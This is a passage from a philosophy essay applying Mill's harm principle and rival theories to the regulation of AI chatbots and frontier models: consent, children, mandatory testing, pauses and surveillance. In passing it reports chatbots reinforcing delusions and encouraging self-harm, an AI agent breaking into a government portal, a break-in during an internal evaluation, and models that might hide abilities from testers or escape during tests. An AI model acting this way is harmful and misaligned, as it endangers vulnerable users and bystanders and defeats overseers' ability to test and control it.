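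Other risks are hidden even from users who know they are talking to a machine. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards for people in distress could become less reliable in long conversations. Users had no way of knowing this, and those who talked to ChatGPT longest probably included many who needed the safeguards most. Two months later the company estimated that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A company can therefore measure things about its product that no user can see, although the estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since people in despair may turn to it for help.

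In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old Californian who had killed himself sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility, noting among other things that its terms forbade anyone under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's permission, and forbade using it for self-harm. On Feinberg's account, such terms are weak evidence that a user accepted a risk. Few people read them, and those who do wouldn't learn from a ban on some use that the safeguards may fail.

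Saunders mentions in a footnote that if someone is to blame for not knowing about a danger, we might treat him as if he had consented to it. That seems fair to an adult who dismissed a plain warning in the middle of the screen, but not to one who missed a warning on page 14 of a document.

Feinberg's model works best for a choice made at one moment, but emotional dependence on a chatbot grows over months. A user may start freely and later find that she can't stop. Her first choice might still cover this if she knew it could happen, as it does for a smoker who started knowing that cigarettes are addictive. If nobody told her, she did not consent to the risk of something like an addiction. A company could respond by letting her set a usage limit while she is feeling well that she can't lift when she is feeling low, so that only her own decision would restrict her.

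**Persuasion.** Chatbots can also influence the choice itself. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems persuaded people better than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't show that the donors acted involuntarily. If a chatbot gives someone good reasons to support a charity and she gives it ten pounds, she has changed her mind, and Mill wanted people to argue with one another. But a seller could use such a system to talk customers out of leaving, or to reassure them about the system's dangers. Feinberg's condition about manipulation would matter if the system did this by lying or by exploiting their loneliness.

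A warning may not help much in that case, since a person can know that a salesman is persuasive and still buy the car. The EU's AI Act therefore goes beyond disclosure. It bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability. A regulator would struggle to enforce that ban without testing how a chatbot behaves when a user tries to leave.

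### Children

Mill exempts children from the harm principle. Cohen-Almagor notes in *Between Autonomy and State Regulation* that Mill also thought governments should step in for people who can't judge their own interests, and that he supported compulsory education. Saunders doesn't need a separate exemption for children, because if they can't validly consent, any harm to them is non-consensual. He also thinks competence is a matter of degree, so a fourteen-year-old might be able to decide what to eat but not make more momentous decisions.

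The best-known lawsuits over chatbots concern teenagers. The Florida case in which a judge declined to treat a chatbot's words as speech arose from the suicide of a fourteen-year-old who had been using Character.AI, a service offering chatbots with invented personalities. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle that case and several similar ones. More families sued OpenAI in November 2025, some over the deaths of adults. By the beginning of 2026, none of these cases had produced a verdict on how far a chatbot could be responsible for a suicide.

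Lawmakers have acted faster than the courts. Since January 2026, California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. When they know a user is a minor, they must also tell the user that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025 would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s chat freely with its characters in November 2025, before any law required it to.

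None of these rules requires a company to test its chatbot before releasing it. The closest California came was a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in October 2025. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other things. To comply, a company would have had to check for such behaviour first. Newsom objected that the bill might amount to a complete ban for minors. He had a point, because nobody can show that a chatbot will never say something harmful. A duty to test chatbots and fix any faults found would have avoided this problem.

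Protecting children also burdens adults. A company that must treat minors differently has to find out who they are, and the surest way is to make everyone prove their age. Someone who wants to talk to a chatbot about his marriage may reasonably object to showing his passport first. Mill's exemption for children doesn't settle how much inconvenience adults must accept on their behalf. Unlike age checks, a test of how the chatbot treats a distressed teenager requires nothing from adult users, and the resulting repairs probably help them too.

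### Does testing make consent possible?

A medicine's label can list side effects only because someone has looked for them. If nobody has checked whether a chatbot encourages delusions in long conversations, its maker can honestly say that it knows of no such risk. A user who accepts the product hasn't accepted that danger, because nobody could have told her about it. On this argument, a testing law gives her the information she needs to choose, rather than overriding her choice. Mill's case for labelling poison applies here too, since it is hard to see why a buyer would want the danger to be unknown.

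This soft-paternalist argument is quite modest, because the state coerces only the company. It no longer applies once the company has tested the chatbot and told users the results in a way they can understand. An adult who still wants the chatbot has then given the consent that was missing. The state would need another reason to keep it from her, such as danger to other people. A bad test result should therefore have different consequences depending on who is at risk. The state may hold back a model that can help someone start an epidemic, but if a chatbot makes some adults dependent on it, the company should tell them.

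In *Respect Patients’ Choices to Self-Medicate* (Cato Unbound, 2017), Jessica Flanigan objects to drug approval and doubts that the state may require even the tests. She considers it inconsistent that doctors must respect a competent patient's refusal of treatment, even if she will die without it, while the same patient may not take an unapproved drug that she thinks is worth the risk. Flanigan argues that whether a risk is acceptable depends on what a person values, and regulators are not experts on that. She adds that patients can consent to the risks of a dangerous drug but do not consent to dying while officials review it.

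Flanigan would let public agencies and private bodies certify drugs, and let people buy uncertified ones. Pharmacists could keep some drugs behind the counter to check that a buyer is competent, and addicts could put themselves on a register that blocks their access. Roberts (2020), in *How to Regulate the Right to Self-Medicate*, explains that this would mean abolishing compulsory testing before sale. Manufacturers could not mislead people about risks they knew of, but Flanigan thinks people can validly consent to unknown risks as long as they know that the risks are unknown.

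If that is right, a chatbot company could skip the tests and label its product "untested". People do consent to unknown risks, as volunteers in the first trials of a new drug do, but those volunteers know they are in an experiment, and doctors watch them closely. Someone who sees "untested" on every chatbot in the app store will soon stop noticing the word, and can't choose a tested chatbot if there aren't any. Feinberg and Saunders both want stronger evidence of consent where the possible harm is greater, and using a product labelled "untested" is weak evidence of consent.

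Roberts sympathises with Flanigan but thinks she needs to say more about how people would get the information. He imagines a walker who comes to a dangerous bridge. A certification board lists the bridge as unsafe on its website, but the walker has never seen the site and doesn't know about the danger. Even Flanigan would allow someone to stop him and tell him. Similarly, a company could publish its chatbot's test results in a technical report and users might still not know about the risks.

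Flanigan's argument also applies less well to chatbots than to drugs. She relies partly on the importance of decisions about one's own body, and on patients who may die waiting for a drug. A companion chatbot can matter a great deal to a lonely person, but hardly anyone will die because testing delays it by three weeks. Outside laboratories can also buy a pill and analyse it, but they can't study how a chatbot affects people over six months of private conversations, because only the company has the records.

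She has a point about false reassurance. She suggests that some people take more opioids because a doctor they trust has prescribed them. Government approval of a chatbot could similarly encourage a depressed man to treat it as a therapist. That is a good reason to publish the test findings rather than just announce that the chatbot passed.

Mill would also ask whether the state can inform people without coercing anyone. According to Cohen-Almagor, Mill's *Principles of Political Economy* distinguished commands, which need a strong justification, from government advice and government agencies that operate alongside private ones. A public institute could test chatbots as soon as they go on sale and publish the results. Testing at that point would be too late for a model that could help someone make a virus, but it might often be soon enough to warn people about a chatbot that makes them lonelier.

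But the institute could not discover what only the company knows, and a warning would come too late for a user in crisis during the first week. So to protect adult users, the state can justifiably require companies to run basic tests of how a chatbot responds to people in distress and to disclose what their own records show. The state has a weaker case for requiring outside evaluation of every chatbot before release than for requiring it of models that endanger strangers.

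### When do people override the uninformed?

Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, tested whether people follow Mill's rule that ignorance can justify interference. He gave each of 600 students power over another person's choice between a fixed sum of money and a lottery that paid one euro more on average but had a one-in-five chance of paying nothing. Each student could let the person choose or impose one of the options, and the student's own pay didn't depend on what happened.

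When the other person knew nothing about the odds, 22% of the students overrode that person's choice, compared with about 8% when the person knew the odds. Similarly, in an earlier experiment with 300 students, fewer students interfered the more times the other person could watch the lottery run before deciding.

Grossmann also let the students tell an uninformed person the odds, and about 80% did so. Half of the students could also override the person's choice. In that group, 24% of those who withheld the information imposed an option, compared with 6% of those who shared it. Grossmann estimates that about 3% of people keep others ignorant and then decide for them.

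These results fit a policy of testing and disclosure quite well, since most people who could correct the ignorance did so and did not interfere with the choice. But the results cover only students and small sums, and that people behave as Mill recommended doesn't make him right.

Two further findings suggest how regulators might go wrong. When students knew only that the chooser had an even chance of being informed, 31% interfered, more than when they knew that the chooser was uninformed. Grossmann can only speculate about why. An official who makes rules for millions of chatbot users is always unsure which of them are informed. Among students who imposed an option on a chooser whose real preference they knew, 80% imposed the fixed sum when both preferred it, but only 52% imposed the lottery when both preferred that. If officials are like these students, they may forbid risks that both they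 and the public would be willing to take.

### One chatbot, four users

In this invented example, four people use a company's companion chatbot. Tests show that three in every hundred heavy users withdraw from their friends within six months, and that the chatbot sometimes agrees with delusions in long conversations.

A seventy-year-old widower has read the test results and likes to talk to the chatbot in the evenings. A woman with depression uses it because an advertisement falsely claimed that it had been tested as a therapy. A thirteen-year-old boy has lied about his age to use it. A man who believes that his neighbour is poisoning him talks to it for hours each night. It agrees with him, and he has begun to talk about stopping her.

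Mill, Saunders and Feinberg would agree about most of these people. The American philosopher Sarah Conly is the most likely to disagree. In *Against Autonomy* (2013) she defends hard paternalism because she thinks people are bad at choosing the means to their own ends. They want to live long and save for old age, but they smoke and spend the money. She would let the state stop them if the behaviour conflicts with their own long-term goals and the measure works, has benefits that exceed its costs, and is the most efficient way of getting the result. She would ban cigarettes on this basis.

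| User | Mill | Saunders | Feinberg | Conly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed widower | Leave him alone | No reason to interfere | Leave him alone if his choice is voluntary enough | Restrict the product if it defeats most users' own goals |
| Misinformed woman | Correct the claim, then let her choose | Protect her until she knows the facts | Correct the claim, then let her choose | Correct the claim, and restrict the product if that doesn't work |
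| Boy of thirteen | Protect him | Protect him, since he cannot consent to serious harm | Protect him, since he is not competent | Protect him |
| Man who threatens his neighbour | Restrain him | Restrain him, since she has not consented | Restrain him | Restrain him |

Conly, Feinberg and Mill disagree most clearly about the widower. The chatbot serves his aim of having company, so Conly would not object to his using it. But a law can't exempt every user who is content with the chatbot. If most heavy users wanted friends and were losing them because of the chatbot, she could support a daily limit for everyone. Feinberg would ask only whether the widower understood the risk and chose freely. Mill would let the widower's friends try to talk him out of it, but would allow nothing more.

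Conly's conditions are hard to meet on current evidence. Chatbots may make their heavy users lonelier, or those users may have been lonely already. Until researchers know which, they can't say that a daily limit would work or that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. Pope, a legal scholar who also defends some hard paternalism, likewise requires strong evidence and a significant harm. Hard paternalists therefore need the tests as much as liberals do, since without them they can't justify the restrictions they favour.

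The woman with depression is the clearest case for disclosure. The company deceived her, so Mill, Feinberg, Saunders and Conly would all let the state act against it. If she learns the truth and keeps using the chatbot because she finds it comforting, Mill and Feinberg would leave the decision to her, provided her illness hasn't impaired her judgement too badly. Saunders would too, but he would want good evidence of her consent because the risk is serious. Conly would point out that many people don't change their behaviour after reading a warning.

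The boy's lie about his age doesn't count as consent. It may count in the company's defence if the company made a reasonable effort to check his age, but that affects whether to punish the company, not whether the boy needs protecting.

The fourth man may be happy with his chatbot, but his neighbour has not consented to the risk. In the first case of this kind to reach the courts, in December 2025, the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid beliefs about her. Whether or not a court finds that the chatbot contributed, the case shows that an effect on a user can also endanger someone else. Testing whether a chatbot agrees with delusions therefore protects the people around users as well as the users themselves. On that ground, the state could require the test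 and make the company repair the chatbot even if every user had read the warning and accepted the risk.

### Do users' injuries harm everyone who pays for them?

People who want to protect adults from themselves often avoid paternalism by pointing to the cost to others. A chatbot user who has a breakdown may need a hospital bed, which other people pay for through taxes or insurance premiums. If that counts as harm to others, the state could restrict the chatbot without overriding anyone's judgement about their own good.

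Christensen (2022), in *Harm and Helmets*, considers whether the cost of accidents to other people justifies laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets. A serious road accident in the United States costs society about $1 million. Split evenly among the country's 200 million drivers, that is half a cent each, and split among only 1% of them, it is 50 cents each. Christensen thinks that such small losses violate nobody's rights, and that adding them together doesn't create a violation. He argues that if people had a right not to bear them, the state could also regulate where people eat dinner and how many children they have, since these choices affect other people's finances too.

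The same arithmetic works for chatbots. If a user's breakdown costs an insurer $50,000 and the insurer has 10 million customers, each pays half a cent. But a thousand breakdowns would cost each customer $5, and ten thousand would cost $50. Christensen concedes that costs might add up to what Feinberg calls an accumulative harm, but he says someone must first show that people have a right to public finances in a certain condition. This reply works if harm requires a wrong, as it does on Feinberg's definition. On Saunders's reading of Mill, a loss can be a harm even if it wrongs nobody, so the $50 loss would count as a harm, although it would justify only a light restriction.

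Christensen's next objection is harder to answer. Motorcyclists who wear helmets also have expensive accidents. By his estimate, a helmet law would remove less than 20% of the costs that riders impose on others, while a ban on motorcycles would remove all of them. People who die in accidents also need less medical care than those who survive with terrible injuries, so a state that cared only about costs might prefer accidents to be fatal. Supporters of helmet laws want neither a ban nor more deaths, because their real concern is the riders' lives.

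Cost is an equally poor guide to which chatbots to restrict. A chatbot that persuades a depressed man to see a psychiatrist raises his insurer's costs. One that keeps him company for ten years, so that he never sees a doctor, may lower them, but nobody who worries about companion chatbots would prefer it.

Christensen's last objection is that the cost argument makes people callous. After a young man without a helmet died in a crash in Michigan, some readers of the local newspaper complained online that people like him raised their premiums, although the other driver had been at fault. This objection concerns the argument's effect more than its soundness. Still, a politician would deserve an angry response if she told the parents of a dead teenager that chatbots should be safer because funerals and hospital beds are expensive.

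Public health rules often aim to protect both the people who must obey them and others. *A broader liberty*, an article on Mill and public health, says that seat belt and motorcycle helmet rules exist mainly to protect the wearer, though scholars also point to benefits for others. Mill disliked using such benefits as a pretence. If the state was going to punish adults for not taking care of themselves, he wrote, "I would rather it were for their own sake".

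The state may intervene when an adult's choices cause losses to particular other people. If a father spends every evening with a chatbot while his children go unfed, the state may make him feed them, just as it could if he neglected them to drink or read.

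## Does the argument allow too much, and would another principle do better?

The case for compulsory testing rests on a small chance of a very large harm. A government that wants to close a laboratory or read private messages can often cite the same kind of risk. If the argument for testing also supports those measures, liberals have a reason to distrust it.

### Can everyone claim harm?

In November 1998 fourteen neighbourhoods in Chicago voted to close their liquor stores and bars. Mayor Richard Daley said people were voting to protect house prices, children and the elderly, and did not call drinking a vice.

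In *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* (1999), the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argues that in the 1960s, people who wanted to ban pornography or gay sex called them immoral, and liberals answered that neither hurt anyone. By the 1990s, supporters of such restrictions were citing harm. San Francisco and New York moved to close gay bathhouses because of AIDS, and Mayor Rudolph Giuliani of New York cracked down on graffiti and begging because he thought minor disorder led to murder. Critics of drug laws, who had called marijuana use a victimless crime, also began to cite the harm done by the war on drugs.

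When both sides can point to a real harm, showing that harm exists doesn't settle the dispute. Legislators have to decide which harm is worse, and Harcourt thinks the harm principle can't help them. Feinberg suggested comparing how vital each interest is to the person who has it, how far other interests reinforce it, and its moral quality. Harcourt asks how anyone could use a principle about harm to judge the moral quality of an interest. Feinberg conceded that legislators must ultimately rely on their own fallible judgement.

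In the debate over AI, supporters of a testing law talk about engineered viruses, and opponents talk about patients who will wait longer for a drug that a delayed model might have helped to find. Both concerns count under the harm principle, but the principle doesn't determine which should prevail.

Harcourt thinks that checking whether alleged harms are real would not be enough to keep the harm principle narrow, because some harm follows from almost everything people do. He did some of this checking himself, by reanalysing a study that linked disorder to crime. On his reading, Mill, Feinberg and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart could keep the principle narrow only by adding other values to it: human self-development for Mill, equal respect for persons for Feinberg, and a horror of suffering for Hart. Even then, Mill thought a state could forbid couples to marry if they couldn't show that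 they had the means to support a family.

Harcourt's objection is most damaging to a principle that counts every kind of harm and asks for little evidence. *Harm Principles* points out that many of the usual objections apply to only some versions of the principle. Claims about an AI model are also easier to check than claims about graffiti. A tester can ask a model for help with a virus and see what it provides, but nobody can examine a boy with a spray can and find out whether he will cause a murder. Legislators must still weigh the harms on each side. Harcourt suspects that the principle's collapse may do some good, because it may make legislators count the harm they do to the people they restrict and choose narrow remedies over broad prohibitions.

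### Would it justify watching everyone?

Atomic bombs are hard to build because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A ban on nuclear physics would not have kept the secret for long, and no government could have confiscated all the glass. Punishment would not have deterred people who were willing to die. Bostrom thinks people would have kept destroying cities until governments watched everyone closely enough to catch bomb-makers at work.

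He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at preventing crimes and cooperating with one another. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

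In Bostrom's example of such policing, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers review whatever it flags. The officers can see everything a person types. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He presents the hypothesis as one reason for extensive surveillance, which is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is, and does not say whether other considerations outweigh it.

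The harm-prevention reading of Mill does not rule out the tags in principle, since they would prevent harm to others. The harmful-conduct reading gives more reason to object to them, because a woman who refuses to wear a tag has endangered nobody.

Liberals can argue that the people doing the watching would be dangerous too, without claiming that privacy matters more than a billion lives. Bostrom quotes the libertarian writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that the police may switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would one day be available to someone who wanted to abuse them. A government that could see an attack coming might also fail to stop it, or might use the tags mainly against its critics.

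Bostrom accepts that this is a serious danger. He suggests designing the system so that several independent bodies would have to agree before anyone could look. He also argues that a system built carefully in calm times might be less oppressive than one built in a panic. That is possible, but people would have to accept the risk of tyranny before anyone knew whether the catastrophe was coming.

False alarms are a further problem. If one person in a million would destroy a city, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. Software that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag 8 million innocent people, or a thousand for every real plotter. Bostrom expects that people who had already lost several cities would support locking up a hundred innocents for each plotter. He is probably right, but predicting what frightened people would support does not show that they would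 be justified.

He also discusses narrower measures, such as licences for amateur biologists, background checks in some laboratories, and rules that would leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. A test before release is much more like these than like the tags.

### Where does the argument stop?

A testing law restricts the company that creates the danger, usually for a few weeks, and lets it sell the model if the test finds nothing serious. Heavier measures lack some of these features, so they need stronger evidence.

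In early December 2026 the advocacy group Irreplaceable began a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws.

A pause also stops companies whose models would have passed a safety test, and they can do nothing to earn an exemption. The harm principle could support a pause if the danger arose during development, before anyone could run a release test, or if models routinely hid their abilities from testers. There is some evidence for the first condition, since the Hugging Face break-in began in an internal evaluation. But requiring companies to run such evaluations in secure conditions would deal with the same danger with less burden on companies. The case for a pause would become much stronger if companies followed that rule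 and models kept escaping.

The time during a pause also has to be useful. If Congress spent a six-month pause arguing about which committee was in charge, the public would be no safer at the end unless developers had meanwhile learned to contain their models. A pause therefore needs a stated purpose and a condition for ending it. On Mill's view, public support is not a sufficient reason for a pause either, although 64% of Americans said in a September poll that AI was developing too fast.

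Senator Sanders wants to permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. He argues that many of the world's most knowledgeable people say we cannot control it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares AI companies' pursuit of it to Russian roulette.

If the comparison is right, testing may not solve the problem, because a superintelligence might escape during the tests. The harm principle would then support forbidding companies to build one. Liberal states already forbid citizens to own nuclear weapons, and citizens can't gain the right to own one by passing a test.

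But everyone knows what a nuclear weapon does, and a private citizen has no good use for one. Nobody has settled what would count as a superintelligence, and one that people could control might cure diseases. Sanders's argument supports a ban for as long as nobody knows how to control such a system. To justify a permanent ban, he would have to show that nobody ever will, or that even a controlled superintelligence would be intolerably dangerous. Since Congress can repeal any statute, "permanent" would mean that the law set no date or condition for reconsidering the ban. Researchers who found a method of control would have to persuade Congress to change the law, instead of presenting their evidence to an official with the power to lift the ban.

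**Monitoring private computers.** Suppose someone publishes the weights of a model that runs on an ordinary laptop and can guide a novice through starting an epidemic. No company could then switch it off, and the state could perhaps catch dangerous users only by watching what people do on their own computers.

Monitoring everyone's laptop would be justified only if a laptop were nearly all an attacker needed. An attacker now also needs DNA, equipment and skill. DNA companies screen their orders, and nearly all the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial failed to complete the core tasks even with an AI model and a stocked laboratory. The state can therefore watch a small number of suppliers and leave everyone's laptop alone. That would change if a cheap machine could make DNA at home and an AI system could do the laboratory work. Vaccines and protective equipment would also have to be too slow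 or too weak to stop an outbreak. Even then, the monitoring would have to catch plotters without giving the government a tool for finding its opponents.

A liberal who fears that kind of monitoring has a good reason to support tests before anyone publishes the weights of a very capable model. The case for inspecting private computers is weaker when fewer of them hold dangerous models.

These differences keep compulsory testing well short of a surveillance state, but they depend on facts that could change. The harm principle does not guarantee that the state will never be justified in monitoring private computers, so anyone who wants that guarantee needs another principle.

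### The wrong of interfering

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein uses an example to show that people can wrong one another without doing any harm. A stranger lets himself into your house while you are at work, naps in your bed on his own clean sheets, and leaves without a trace. Most liberals think the state may forbid this, and Ripstein thinks the harm principle, narrowly understood, can't explain why.

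Ripstein starts from Mill's remark that each person is sovereign over his own body and mind, and concludes that anyone who takes it seriously should give up the harm principle. He proposes instead the sovereignty principle, which allows the state to use force to protect people's independence from one another. A stranger who uses your house as if it were his own violates that independence. Archard (2014), in *Informed Consent*, discusses a smaller case, in which someone swabs a person's mouth without permission. He doubts that this violates the person's autonomy, which he thinks demands respect only in critical choices about one's life. He considers it wrong because it is a trespass on the body, although he rejects the ideas that people are sovereign over their bodies and that they own them.

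Ripstein's sovereignty principle suits the AI break-ins of 2026 well. OpenAI's agent did little damage to the Australian Medicare portal, but it entered without permission. Officials who accept the principle can call this a wrong without measuring the damage, and they can require tests of whether a model breaks into systems.

The principle is harder to apply to risks that never lead to harm. If a company releases an untested model and nobody misuses it, nobody has done anything like entering another person's house. A defender of testing could answer that people are not independent of a company that decides alone how much danger they must live with, and that common rules on testing would put everyone on the same terms. This answer is in the spirit of Kant, whose political philosophy Ripstein develops, but critics could say that it stretches "interference" as far as the campaigners Harcourt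 describes stretched "harm".

Tadros (2011) raises a different objection: if preventing harm matters only where someone's sovereignty is at stake, it is hard to explain why it is wrong to harm newborn babies, who are not capable of sovereignty. An engineered virus would kill babies too, and their deaths surely matter in their own right. But Tadros doesn't return to the harm principle, because it can't explain why the state may stop people from interfering with self-sacrifice. If a man locks up a woman to prevent her from giving a kidney to a stranger, she may end up healthier, but he has plainly wronged her. Tadros concludes that lawmakers need to consider both harm and sovereignty. *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023), a chapter on the same dispute, also gives neither principle priority.

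On Ripstein's principle, a company that sells an untested chatbot to a fully informed adult does not interfere with her independence, even if the chatbot makes her miserable, because she consented. If the company lies to her about the risks, it does interfere, because she did not consent to what it did.

### The wrong of unchecked power

A slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still not free, because the master could interfere at any moment and would answer to no one. Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner revived an old republican tradition of political thought (unrelated to the American party) that treats being subject to such power as the central kind of unfreedom. On Pettit's definition, one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity.

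*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies the idea to social media and advertising. A man secretly shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browsing window so that advertisements on other devices don't spoil the surprise. He has changed his behaviour to suit an algorithm and has hardly any power over the company that runs it.

Republicans can justify compulsory testing even if companies would run good tests anyway. To a republican, a company that tests voluntarily is like the kind master, because the public is safe only as long as the company chooses to be careful. People therefore need a legal power to make the company open its models to outsiders and answer for what those outsiders find.

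The same reasoning limits the state, because an official who could hold back a model without giving reasons would be another master. So republicans would want courts to review such decisions, and they would object at least as strongly to the White House's informal pressure on developers as to a statute.

The theory is less helpful on accidents. Pettit counts an act as interference only if it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices. A company that carelessly releases a model has no intentions towards the people a terrorist later uses it to poison, so it isn't clear that the company dominates them. Testing also does little to reduce a company's power. After passing a test, OpenAI would still be a huge company whose decisions affect people who can't vote on them. Hamilton thinks national rules constrain multinational companies too little, so a republican would probably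 regard an American testing law as a small part of what justice requires.

Consent doesn't solve the problem either, since a man who agrees to have a master still has one. A woman who has happily chosen a companion chatbot is still at the mercy of a company that could change the chatbot's personality overnight. She needs a way to complain and a way to move to a competitor without losing years of conversations. Test results would help her choose, but they would give her little power over the company. Republicans do accept some restrictions. Hamilton repeats Pettit's example of an alcoholic who is grateful to a friend for locking the drinks cupboard. The friend interferes without dominating him, and a usage limit that the woman herself requested would be just as acceptable.

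### Counting costs and benefits

A government could also stop looking for a special kind of wrong and ask only whether a law does more good than harm. Mill comes close to this. As Harcourt notes, Mill thought that once conduct damages other people's interests, society may discuss whether interfering would promote the general welfare. Weighing good against harm starts with that discussion, without first asking whether the conduct damages others' interests.

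The invented model had a small chance of helping with a mass attack, which came to 10 expected deaths. If a test and the resulting repairs halve the risk, they prevent 5 expected deaths, which is worth $50 million at the earlier figure of $10 million per life. The state should require the test if it costs less than that, including the cost of the delay to the company and its customers. Nobody has to decide whether the risk is "definite", whether risk is itself a harm, or who is to blame for what users do.

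The method ignores who gains and who loses. Suppose the same model can't be repaired, but saves 300 million users a dollar's worth of effort each. The benefit is $300 million, and ten expected deaths count for only $100 million, so by this method the company should release it. The people who might die need not be users. Feinberg's rule that vital interests count for more would give a reason to refuse this trade, as would Ripstein's emphasis on independence.

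Plain weighing also has trouble with the tags. If they had one chance in 10,000 each year of preventing the death of 15% of humanity, or about 1.2 billion people, they would save 120,000 expected lives, worth $1.2 trillion. At $140 a person they would cost about $1.1 trillion, so on these figures everyone should wear one. An economist would add a price for lost privacy and for the chance that the tags lead to tyranny, which could easily reverse the result. But then the decision to require the tags would depend on two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate.

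Economists normally treat a user's consent as evidence that the product is worth more to her than it costs, but other evidence can outweigh it. If officials had good data showing that most heavy users of a chatbot regretted using it, they could restrict it for everyone's good, including that of an informed widower who enjoys his evening conversations with it. A plain weighing of costs and benefits therefore allows hard paternalism.

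### Is the harm principle only a summary?

Each of these rivals gives a reason for testing that doesn't depend on the harm principle, so the principle may not add anything. Tahzib thinks it adds very little. He sorts theories of harm by whether they depend on other moral commitments and whether they are systematic, and he argues that harm is best defined by a complete moral or political theory, such as Kant's or a libertarian's. On this view, the harm principle is shorthand for whatever that theory says people owe one another.

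Freedom of conscience is an example. On Tahzib's view, the state must leave people's beliefs alone for some more basic reason, perhaps respect for persons, and the usual explanation that beliefs are harmless only restates the conclusion. Supporters of very different laws can therefore all appeal to harm. Someone who wants compulsory seat belts can say that the state owes people protection from their own weakness and harms them by withholding it. A hard paternalist could defend a daily limit on chatbots in the same words. Smith (2004), in *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle*, would therefore retire the principle, which he thinks gives advocates an unearned rhetorical advantage. Tahzib would rather have people argue directly about which of the underlying theories is best.

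The philosopher David Brink, whom Tahzib quotes, rejects this as a reading of Mill, because Mill treats harm as a reason for interfering, not as a label for cases where interference is already justified. Whatever Mill meant, Tahzib is persuasive about disputed cases such as the translator who loses her clients. Once we know whether she was entitled to keep them, we don't need the word "harm" to decide whether interference is justified.

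The harm principle is more useful where moral theories agree about what counts as harm. A Kantian, a libertarian and an economist would give different reasons why the state should prevent an engineered epidemic, but all would agree that it would harm its victims. Legislators can therefore act together on such a case without first settling which theory is right. Smith's complaint becomes serious when someone stretches the word "harm" to cover cases on which legislators disagree. A law can guard against this by naming the harms it covers, as the FRONTIER Act does.
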